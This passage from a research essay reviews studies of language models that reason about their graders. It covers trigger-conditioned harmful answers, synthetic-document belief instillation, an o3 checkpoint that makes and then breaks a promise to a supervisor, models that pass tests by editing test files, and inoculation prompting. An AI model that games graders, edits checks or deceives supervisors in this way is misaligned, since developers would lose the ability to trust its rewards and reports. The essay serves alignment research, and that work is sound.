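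A reinforced habit explains this behaviour as well as a belief about the grader does. Training rewarded exactly that, so John's paragraph may be only a cue, and Khursheed and colleagues present it as an arbitrary trigger. Their main experiment used a trigger unrelated to graders, requests rewritten as mathematics problems, and 60 steps of training raised the rate of harmful answers from 8% to 82%. The training with John also fits a habit. Midway through, the model answered up to a third of the harmful requests without the paragraph, and the rate then fell again. It seems to have become more willing to answer in general before the penalties limited this willingness to requests with the cue.

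The behaviour carried over to similar openings, including a paraphrase that avoided the trigger words, but less so when the user denied being a grader. So the model was responding to more than the exact wording. But habits can attach to meanings as well as words, like the fear of large furry animals in Turner's example. None of the alternative openings introduced a grader with the opposite preference. If the model had refused a user who claimed to mark down harmful answers but still complied with John, that would have been better evidence of a belief.

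The model's stated reasons don't settle the matter either, because training can change the reasons to suit the behaviour. Khursheed and colleagues also trained copies of the model to follow a written set of rules, including one against helping people cause harm, and then rewarded them for breaking that rule. After 120 steps, they gave harmful answers about as often as a model without the rules. Before 92% of those answers, their reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon", compared with 34% for the model without the rules. A policy could similarly learn to mention its grader before an answer it would have given anyway.

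Claims in the prompt can also make it hard to tell the grader from the user. For testing, Khursheed and colleagues used *School of Reward Hacks*, a set of tasks that includes prompts describing how someone will mark the answer. In one, the user asks for a guide to smartphone battery problems and adds that more solutions will earn a higher rating. Before any further training, gpt-oss-20b claimed to offer 66 distinct fixes but listed turning off battery-heavy widgets twice. It may have been gaming the rating or giving the user what he had asked for.

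More capable models may also respond oddly to such claims because they suspect a test. Højmark and colleagues reproduce a transcript in which a model decides to side with users over the grader because it expects graders to reward this. The test would count this model as loyal to users, although it is trying to please a grader. Another model took the grader's stated preference for a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. Prompt-based tests also showed little difference between two o3 checkpoints, which reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A large difference between early and late checkpoints appeared when the researchers changed the models' beliefs by other means.

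### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research put the belief into the model's weights. They used synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model on generated articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. The test prompt then doesn't need to mention a grader, so nothing in it suggests a test of loyalty. The method also helps with claims the model would probably reject in a prompt, such as that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular style of Python.

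Changing one belief isn't enough to show why a model's behavior changed. Suppose the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) over ordinary for-loops, and the model starts writing comprehensions. It may be aiming for the grader's approval, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that mere exposure to thousands of documents about comprehensions might have made the model more likely to use them.

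In early trials, the researchers couldn't use the test to distinguish between models trained to please different parties, because the models changed their behaviour by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents about a fictional European regulation that required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would want to comply with the law, and wrote comprehensions.

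The solution was to set two parties against each other in the same documents and then swap their preferences in a second copy of the model. In the running example, one copy would learn that its grader likes confident answers and users like hedged ones, and the other copy would learn the reverse. Three simple policies would then behave as follows:

| Policy | Grader likes confidence, users like hedges | Grader likes hedges, users like confidence | Gap in the grader's favour |
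|---|---|---|---|
| Confident out of habit | Confident | Confident | 0 |
| Serves its users | Hedged | Confident | −100 points |
| Follows its grader | Confident | Hedged | +100 points |

The gap is the first copy's share of confident answers minus the second copy's. Both copies read equally often about confidence and about hedging, so any effect of the topic alone should cancel out.

Højmark and colleagues measure the gap in log-odds for most of their results, because percentage points understate changes near 0% and 100%. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54%, also 4 points, multiplies them by less than 1.2.

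They tested three choices of coding style that have no right answer: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and code that catches errors or code that stops when one occurs. The grader's rivals were the users of AI coding tools, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control they expected to matter little, the fictional European law. Each copy read about 9,200 documents, half about one party and half about its rival. The documents described only what each party preferred, not AI models following those preferences, because a copy imitating such models would have seemed to be obeying the grader.

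### Models with a known aim

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose aims they had chosen, because a method of this kind could give the same answer for every model. They placed gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of gpt-oss-20b, in workspaces where the user, the grader and OpenAI's leadership wanted different things, and told it to please one of them. For each party, they kept the attempts in which the model did so, had it rewrite its reasoning to present pleasing that party as its own wish, and finetuned a fresh copy on the result. When asked whom they served, the three finetuned models each named the intended party 82% to 99% of the time. In new workspaces, each acted on that party's preference in 67% to 72% of cases.

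On short Python tasks, the contrastive test identified the right party for all three models. With the grader set against users, for instance, the two copies of the grader-pleasing model differed by 81 points in their rate of comprehensions. The test also worked well on three other sets of coding tasks, except that the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on all three. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model, because the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader and training moved it towards users, but not far enough. Their explanation is plausible, but it makes a single gap harder to interpret than a change in the gap from one version of a model to another.

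The documents also changed more than the models' beliefs. After reading them, the three models acted on their chosen party's wishes in only 37% to 46% of cases, down from about 70%, although they still favoured that party about three times as often as either of the others. The test therefore measures a somewhat altered version of the model researchers want to study.

### Style and honesty in o3

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, one for each combination of six pairs of parties, three style choices and two directions, and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. Averaged over all 14 sets, the gap in the grader's favour grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whichever party the grader was paired with. The gap changed much less in the pairs without a grader, such as users against leadership.

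Højmark and colleagues examined several explanations for the rise separately and found that none adequately accounted for it. Two of these were that later checkpoints absorb documents better, and that they reason for longer and so recall more of the documents. The flat results for the other pairs don't fully exclude these two on their own, because a model that cared about its grader from the start, and had no preference among the other parties, would show exactly this pattern if nothing but its memory for the documents improved.

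The rise was clear on the short Python tasks and on a task about a broken promise, but weaker and sometimes uncertain on exercises from a public coding benchmark and on coding tasks with a moral dilemma. Ten of the 14 sets had alignment themes, such as whether to disable a monitoring system. The researchers added these because they expected ambiguous situations to make models think more about grading, so the average probably overstates the effect on routine work.

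Their most striking result concerns honesty. Some documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost and a leadership that demanded honesty, and others swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave the model a programming job that required a file-editing tool. To get access to the tool, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would never use it, so it could finish the job only by breaking its promise. The table shows how often it did.

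| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the job finished | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing hardly changed its behaviour. This was true although the same documents described a leadership that demanded honesty. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour.

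A habit of finishing jobs could explain the 87% but not the fall to 9%, because the documents contain no scores and so could not have reinforced honest behaviour.

Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below where it started. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about promises and honesty made the model more honest in general. Both sets covered honesty, so this doesn't explain the gap between the two copies, but it does mean that neither copy's rate shows what the original model would do.

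The promise task also resembles the situations in the documents, which could have made the lesson unusually easy to apply. So the researchers repeated the test on a task where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies a regulatory report. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

In one transcript of the promise task, chosen for illustration, the model from late in training recalls a document about the leadership treating deception as a failure. It then reasons that graders usually run unit tests and would mark an honest failure as a fail, so it makes the promise while planning to break it. The model combined what it had read with what it already seemed to know about how its work is marked. The research on metagaming found that such reasoning had become more common during the same training.

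These results come from one training run, mostly on short tasks, and from checkpoints that had received no safety training. The experiments don't show how much of this sensitivity remained in the released model. Højmark and colleagues also worry that more capable models might notice that someone had altered their beliefs and hide their preferences. They searched all their transcripts for signs of such suspicion and found no clear cases.

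### Models trained to reward hack

A model that has learned one trick, such as marking difficult tests to be skipped, does not necessarily take graders into account in general. Højmark and colleagues studied this in two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One started from gpt-oss-120b and the other from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Both had learned to pass the tests by changing the test files.

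The table gives the gap in the grader's favour on short Python tasks, for the choice between comprehensions and loops.

| Model | Average over three rivals, before | Average, after reward hacking | Against users, before | Against users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points | 29 points | 83 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points | 0 points | 7 points |

Habit explains this less well than almost any other result in these experiments. Redwood's training rewarded passing tests, not writing comprehensions in one copy and loops in the other, and the documents never mentioned editing test files. Yet learning to edit tests made the gpt-oss model far more likely to write in whichever style it had read that a grader preferred. Reinforcement seems to have strengthened a more general tendency to find out what the grader rewards and produce it. Turner's account allows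 for this if some of the successful attempts already included thoughts about the grader.

The difference between the two models is also consistent with Redwood's impression during training that the gpt-oss model had a stronger tendency to reward hack and reasoned about it more openly.

The result is weaker outside the short Python tasks. On the promise task, where the researchers looked only at coding style, the gap for the Kimi hacker was small or even negative. Neither version of Kimi wrote much error-handling code, whatever the documents described, and the copies that had read about error handling mentioned anything from the documents in only about 1% of attempts. A small gap can therefore mean either that a model doesn't try to satisfy its grader or that it didn't recall the documents.

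The documents may also have weakened the hacking. After reading them, the gpt-oss hacker edited the test file in only 2% of attempts at a task with an impossible test, no more often than the unmodified model. It still got the impossible test to pass in 39% of attempts, against 16% for the unmodified model, usually by writing a special case into its program.

Anthropic has intervened on a model's representation of its grader without using documents. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model's internal activations distinguish environments that are easy to exploit from those that aren't, and that both this distinction and the model's unwritten reasoning about graders grow during training. When researchers pushed the activations away from the pattern that represents the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.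 Together, these results suggest that the model was using its representation of the grader to earn reward, though the fall in reward alone could mean that the push had damaged the model generally.

### Exploits that training never rewarded

The style experiments show that models follow a grader's harmless preferences, but not that a policy would exploit a flaw in its reward model because it had read about the flaw. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) came closer to showing this. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, finetuned a model on documents about biases that reward models supposedly have. They then trained it to exploit some of these biases, and it generalised to the ones that this training had left out.

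In the running example, the documents might report that reward models score both bold text and a confident tone too highly. Training would then reward only bold text. If the model also stopped hedging, reinforcement couldn't be the reason, since training never rewarded confident answers. The model would have to connect confidence with bold text, and the obvious connection is that the documents describe both as features that reward models overrate.

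The aim of serving users is a less likely explanation here than it was for comprehensions. Calling a preference a bias of reward models implies that it is a mistake, so a model that aimed to please its users would have a reason to ignore it.

The experiment differs from ordinary training. Marks and colleagues supplied the knowledge of the biases and then rewarded the model for using it, which may have taught it to act on whatever it had read about reward models. So the result shows that a policy can move from a few rewarded exploits to others it knows only by description, but not how often this happens when developers are trying to prevent it, or when the policy's knowledge comes from scattered papers in its pretraining text.

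### How deep a belief from documents goes

All of these results depend on documents producing something that works like a real belief. Jose and Stastny had a good way to check this, because they trained their model further after it had read the last section's documents, which presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in training environments.

By the usual measures, the documents had worked. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking when asked directly, and applied the idea in related tasks. It kept this view in debates, when criticising its own answers, and under system prompts designed to shake it. It also judged its own hacking more leniently. If it had really come to see hacking as acceptable, learning to hack should not have made it misbehave in other ways.

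There was good reason to expect this, because the same message worked when the researchers put it in the prompt during reinforcement learning. Models told in the prompt that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour learned to hack, but otherwise misbehaved about as little as models that never hacked. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found this remedy the most reliable. The documents had the opposite effect, and all four runs with them ended with worse misbehaviour scores than any of the five runs without them. If the documents made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 126, because there are 126 ways to divide nine runs into groups of four and five. One version of the reassuring prompt also became unreliable on models that had read the documents, although the prompt and the documents carried the same message.

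Jose and Stastny think the documents failed because they had to break the model's existing connection between reward hacking and bad behaviour. As a check, they wrote other documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical views, a connection the model had no reason to hold or reject. Models that read these and then learned to hack did take on the views. Documents can apparently add a new connection that steers later learning, but have unpredictable effects when they contradict an old one.

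The finding also somewhat supports the habit view. The model's outputs described hacking as acceptable, but reinforcing hacking still increased other misconduct, as if the stated belief did not affect what the reward strengthened. This fits Turner's suggestion that the effects of reward depend on the concepts a network already has.

Shallow beliefs are less of a problem for the contrastive experiments than they might seem. Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour straight after training on the documents, with no further reinforcement learning that could erode a shallow belief. Shallow beliefs would also tend to shrink the gap between the two copies, because a model that forgets or disregards what it has read about its grader behaves the same in both. And a grader's preference about quotation marks is a new fact that contradicts little of what the model already believes, much like the ethical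 views in Jose and Stastny's check.

The honesty experiment is more open to doubt. One of the two copies of the model had to believe that OpenAI's leadership wanted the job finished at any cost, but a model built by OpenAI has probably learned that the company wants it to be honest. If the documents failed to override what it already knew, this copy would have thought that the grader and the leadership both wanted honesty, and that keeping the promise would please both. The fall to 9% would then show how the model behaves when the grader and the leadership agree, rather than that it follows the grader when they disagree. This doubt doesn't apply to the other copy, which broke its promise 87% of the time, because it only had to believe that its developers valued honesty.

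## Whether keeping the reward model hidden protects its designer

If text about its grader can change what a policy does, a developer has to decide how much of that text to show it. She can give the policy only scores, put the whole rubric or the grader's code in its working files, or reveal part of the reward model. Cohen and colleagues describe how a bank can reveal part of a linear rule by publishing the weight on one feature, naming the features with the largest weights, or naming features that the rule ignores, as companies do when they state that they don't consider race or gender. A developer could similarly tell the policy that the reward model ignores length.

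### Failures that training corrects

The main argument against hiding a rule is the price of opacity, which arises in Ghalme and colleagues' model because applicants act only once. A qualified applicant who stops just short of the threshold learns of her mistake only when the bank refuses her, and that refusal is also an error for the bank.

A policy can adapt to a hidden reward model because it is graded many times during training. Suppose a hidden grader passes a mathematics answer only if it shows the working. The policy is able to show its working, but omits it nine times in ten because it expects graders to look only at the result. Answers with working score 1 and the rest score 0, so training makes answers with working more common. Under plain gradient ascent, their share rises from 10% to 90% in about 27 units of time. The developer also loses little when a training sample fails, since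 she cares about the final policy.

The basic mechanism behind the price of opacity mostly disappears in training, but some related problems remain. If the policy showed its working only once in 10,000 answers, the same improvement would take about 10,000 units of time. A wrong expectation about the grader can keep a good kind of answer out of the samples for a whole run, though one sentence in the prompt might correct that expectation.

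Secretly changing the rule also still hurts the designer. If a developer replaces the reward model halfway through a run, the policy's habits keep it fitting the old one at first, much as memory keeps Shao and colleagues' applicants following old admission rules. Another of their results probably doesn't carry over. Their university does worse because it sees only an applicant's altered features and can't tell what she was like before, whereas a developer can run the reference policy on the same prompt and see what it would have written.

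Once training ends, a model that meets an unfamiliar grader must again guess how it will be scored, and it can't learn from the result. For example, Zhong and colleagues' trained models did worse on solvable tasks when they couldn't see the tests.

### Pay schemes that keep workers guessing

Economists have an older argument for secrecy. In 1830, Jeremy Bentham argued that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they couldn't know which part the examiners would test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) gives the example of *U.S. News*, which published the weights in its ranking of American law schools. Some schools then cut full-time enrollment to raise their median test score, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

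In a model by Ederer and colleagues, an employer wants a worker to divide his effort between two tasks. The worker finds one of them easier, and only he knows which. If the employer publishes a linear pay rule, the worker puts too much effort into the easier task. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published linear rule can make both types of worker spend effort on both tasks, even if the employer offers a menu of rules. In their alternative, the employer writes two pay rules, each favouring a different task, and commits to choosing one at random. The worker has to divide his effort before he knows which rule applies.

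Suppose a worker has ten hours, and an open rule pays $10 an hour for either of two tasks. He spends all ten hours on the easier one and earns $100. Under the secret scheme, one task pays $18 an hour and the other $2, but he doesn't know which. If he spends all his time on one task, he is equally likely to earn $180 or $20, an average of $100. If he divides his time equally, he earns $100 for certain. A worker who dislikes risk will therefore divide his time, unless he strongly prefers one task.

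Secrecy costs the employer money here too, because a worker who doesn't balance his effort completely faces some risk, and she has to pay him more to accept it. Ederer and colleagues show that some open rule is better than the secret scheme if the worker has no private information about his preferences, if he isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer doesn't gain much from balance. Secrecy is better, for example, when the worker only slightly prefers one task, because the employer then does almost as well as if she knew which task he found easier.

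### Hidden and disclosed rules in Nairobi

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) compared hidden and disclosed rules in a field experiment. They gave 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi an app that recorded phone use, including the number of calls and texts but not their content. The app imitated lending apps common in Kenya, which use such data to decide on loans.

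In the first weeks, participants received either a fixed payment or a payment for changing one behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The researchers used these weeks to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Later, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) a week if it guessed that they were, for example, high earners or intelligent. It calculated the payment using a linear rule with at most three features of their phone use.

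The researchers randomly assigned the target, the rule and the amount of information. Participants with a hidden rule learned only the target and the maximum reward. Those with a disclosed rule also saw the formula in words and a calculator with sliders that showed what different behaviour would earn. Nobody who had seen the formula for a target later received a hidden challenge for the same target (online appendix, 2026).

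The standard rules were fitted to behaviour from weeks when nobody had a reason to change, while the robust rules allowed for gaming. In the researchers' model, a person who earns b for each unit of change, and spends c · m²/2 in effort to change by m units, changes by b/c units. The standard rule for high earners took off 0.395 shillings for each text sent, and the estimated c was 0.035, so a person who knew the rule should send about 11 fewer texts a week. The robust rule took off only 0.107 shillings, which gives about 3 fewer.

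The table shows the average error over all targets. The error is the root mean square difference between what the app paid and what it would have paid if it had known the person's real characteristics.

| Rule | Hidden | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%, with a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. Disclosing the robust rule instead produced an error only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule, close to the 9.8% the researchers' model had predicted. The estimates differ between versions of the paper. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) reported 23% and about 8%, and *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) reported 17% and 6%. For the high-earner target alone, disclosing the standard rule raised its error by about 4%, well within the margin of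 error.

Both rules performed better when hidden than when disclosed, so hiding them helped the designer here. When participants didn't know the rule, only 38.5% of their estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction it rewarded, compared with 75.4% when they knew it.

These wrong guesses did the designers little harm. The hidden standard rule had an error of $3.78, compared with the $3.66 the researchers would have expected if nobody had changed their behavior. The right payment depended on a fixed characteristic, such as income, and the researchers had fitted the rule to estimate it from ordinary phone use, so nobody had to change for the rule to work. In Ghalme and colleagues' example, by contrast, qualified people had to change to reach a threshold, and a wrong guess left them below it.

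Whether secrecy helps thus depends largely on whether the designer needs her subjects to change. A developer does, because she trains the policy to improve it. She wants it to respond to the parts of the reward that track quality and ignore the bonus for a confident tone. In principle, she could describe those parts and keep the bonus secret, much as Cohen and colleagues' bank does with a partial announcement. But if she knew about the bonus, she could usually correct the reward model instead, so partial disclosure would help her mainly when retraining the reward model would be too expensive.

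The experiment also measured people's first attempts to guess a rule, over single weeks. Borrowers who use real lending apps have longer to learn. According to the 2023 version, several lenders restricted their lending after people gamed their rules. A policy receives a great many scores, so it is more like the borrowers who use real apps than the people in the experiment.

### Rotating reward models

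A developer could copy Ederer and colleagues' employer and choose at random between two reward models for each response. But this wouldn't make a policy cautious in the way it makes a worker cautious. If the program uses reward model A or B with equal probability, the average update is

½ · r_A · ∇ log p + ½ · r_B · ∇ log p = ½(r_A + r_B) · ∇ log p,

which is the update from a single reward model that averages the two. Plain policy gradient responds only to the average score, however uncertain the policy is about where the score came from. (GRPO rescales the scores within each group, so for it the equality is only approximate.) Björkegren and colleagues make the same point about their own model, in which people who don't mind risk respond to the rule they expect on average.

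Averaging reward models can still help a great deal. In the earlier Vanuatu example, the confident wrong answer scored 3, and the best policy at β = 0.25 gave it 29.7% of the time. Suppose a second reward model gives the hedged answers the same scores as the first but scores the confident wrong answer 0. That answer's average score is then 1.5, and the best policy gives it only 0.1% of the time. This works whether or not the policy knows about both reward models.

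Rotating among reward models doesn't protect the designer if the models share a flaw. *One Bias After Another* found that every reward model it tested scored a wrong answer stated without hedging above a hedged one, so a designer who rotated among them would still reward confidence.

The designer could also take the lower of the two scores for each response, which builds the worker's dislike of risk into the reward. A response then gets a high reward only if both models score it highly. This is safer than averaging if the flaw is large, but it also lowers the reward for good responses that one of the models wrongly scores low.

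Many companies keep their rules secret and also retrain them regularly, replacing a rule once people have learned to game it. In a simulation of this by Björkegren and colleagues, the retrained rule came close to the robust one after about four rounds and then got worse. For one of the two targets, it ended up less accurate than before any retraining. Each new rule was fitted to the behaviour that the previous rule had caused, and that behaviour changed as soon as the new rule took effect. A developer who patches her reward model after every exploit could have the same problem.

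### Scores that give less away

A designer can also limit what each score reveals. Blum and Hardt, who devised the leaderboard attack, proposed a defence in 2015 called the Ladder. It works like this:

1. The organiser scores each submission privately.
2. If the score beats the best published score by at least a fixed step, she publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step.
3. Otherwise, she shows the contestant the old best score again.

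In the attack, the contestant submitted 1,000 random lists of 10,000 labels, used each list's score to decide whether to keep or reverse it, and then took a majority vote. Suppose the Ladder's step is one percentage point and the first list scores about 50%. Another random list must reach 51% to change the leaderboard, and only about 2.3% of them do. After that, a list must reach 52%, and only about one in 30,000 does. The contestant will probably see the leaderboard change only once after the first entry. He then has one list that is about 51% accurate and can't tell which of the others to reverse, so the majority vote no longer works. Each reply carries about 0.16 bits of information before that change and about 0.0005 bits after it.

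The Ladder isn't suitable as a training signal, because the optimiser needs to know which of several ordinary responses scored higher. A developer could use it to choose between saved versions of a policy, and it would prevent her from picking a version for a small lucky gain on a fixed set of test questions. But it wouldn't protect her from a flaw in the reward model that applies to every question. For example, a policy that stops hedging may gain far more than one step, and the Ladder would publish the gain.

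Rounding the scores during training is a weaker measure. In an earlier example, the word "certainly" was worth 1/11 of a point, and other differences made scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, so about 20 answers containing the word were enough to detect the bonus. If the developer replaces the scores with pass or fail, and about half of the answers pass, the word raises the pass rate from 50% to about 67%, which takes about 33 answers to detect. If she sets the bar so high or low that nearly all answers get the same result, the bonus becomes much harder to detect, but so does any real improvement.

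A held-out grader, such as Hu and colleagues' second checker, never supplies a training score, so it gives the policy nothing to learn from. Some information still leaks if the developer uses it to choose between versions. Picking the best of 16 versions passes on at most 4 bits, which is harmless once but can add up if done every day. The held-out grader must also lack the training grader's flaws. If both prefer a confident tone, training would appear to be going well even if the policy had only learned to sound confident.

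### An open rule with weaker incentives

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, offer an alternative to secrecy. They study a designer who allocates something based on data that people can manipulate. She can commit in advance to a rule that responds less strongly to the data than would seem best once the data are in. This gives people less reason to manipulate, so the data become more informative and the allocation is more accurate on balance.

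Training has a close equivalent. Halving every reward has the same effect on the best policy as doubling β, the price of moving away from the reference policy. In the Vanuatu example:

| β | Hedged correct answer | Hedged wrong answer | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 69.8% | 0.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| 1 | 86.3% | 13.6% | 0.1% |

Doubling β from 0.25 to 0.5 nearly eliminates the exploit and raises the share of correct answers by 24 points. Doubling it again also nearly stops the policy from learning to prefer correct answers. These results don't depend on what information the policy has about the reward model, because the formula already assumes that the policy responds to every score. A developer who chooses β well therefore has less need to keep the reward model hidden, although she has to choose β without knowing how large the flaw is.

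### Permitting the exploit

A developer who suspects that her grader has flaws can tell the policy that it may exploit them. In this method, called inoculation prompting, the developer adds a line to the training prompt that permits the unwanted behaviour, then removes the line after training. Tan et al. and Wichers et al. introduced it in 2025 for models that learn from example answers. Jose and Stastny used it in reinforcement learning, telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."

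The prompt isn't meant to prevent the exploit. The models still learned to hack, but hacking no longer spread into other misbehaviour.

Both sides of the dispute about habits and beliefs can explain this. On Turner's account, reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded action. When the policy hacks without permission, that may include a willingness to break rules, but when the prompt permits hacking, it is more likely to be a willingness to follow the prompt. If the policy instead acts on beliefs about its grader and its developers, the prompt gives it an innocent explanation for why hacking is rewarded, so it needn't conclude that the developers approve of cheating.

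In the running example, the developer could add "Sound sure of yourself in this exercise, even when you aren't" to every training prompt. A policy that dropped its hedges would then be following instructions, and she would hope that it hedged again once the line was gone. But if every training prompt contains the line, training never penalises bluffing without it. This could matter, because in Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, harmful answers earned a reward when the prompt contained a particular paragraph, and for a while they spread to prompts without it. Only further penalties brought the rate down.

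The results of inoculation prompting vary. According to Jose and Stastny, Golechha and colleagues (2026) trained other models to reward hack and found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy and cite work by Dubiński and colleagues (2026) in which models still generalised in undesirable ways. Other researchers have found that a prompt may need to specifically describe a complex behaviour to inoculate a model against it.

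This last finding creates a dilemma, because a more specific prompt also tells the policy more about the exploit, so the policy is likely to use it sooner. Jose and Stastny mention faster hacking as a known drawback of the method. Secrecy keeps the exploit rare. If the policy never finds it, the developer has nothing to inoculate against, but if the policy does find it, it may learn that cheating is rewarded. Secrecy is therefore probably better for exploits that a run is unlikely to sample, and inoculation for those that it will almost certainly find.

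Inoculation prompting also works only if the developer controls the training prompts. Jose and Stastny wanted protection that would last through later training by someone else, so they tried synthetic documents, but the documents made the later misbehaviour worse.

### How secrecy wears away

A developer can hide her reward model's weights from the policy, but she has less control over the next model's pretraining text. Researchers publish lists of reward-model biases, and evaluators such as METR describe the hacks they find in detail. Developers' reports include transcripts in which models reason about graders. Some of this text will probably end up in later models' pretraining data, and those models could then start reinforcement learning with better guesses about their graders.

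The experiments with synthetic documents show that such text can change a policy's behaviour and make it learn to hack faster. But the models were trained on a high concentration of these documents. Jose and Stastny mixed about 200 million tokens of them with an equal amount of ordinary text. Accounts of reward hacking make up a tiny part of any normal pretraining corpus, so the experiments don't show how much a model learns from scattered papers.

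Information can also leak through the policy, since its responses carry traces of its reward model, as Beigi and colleagues' reconstruction showed. People post a released model's answers online, and those answers may end up in later models' pretraining data. If an earlier reward model favoured a confident tone, its policy's answers will tend to sound confident, and the next policy may start out hedging less.

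If researchers didn't publish the flaws they find in reward models, policies would learn about them more slowly, but so would people who could fix them. Developers removed the preference for long answers from newer reward models after researchers had documented it. New descriptions also take time to reach policies. A model that finished pretraining in 2025 can't learn about an exploit from a description published in 2026, unless it can search the web while it trains.
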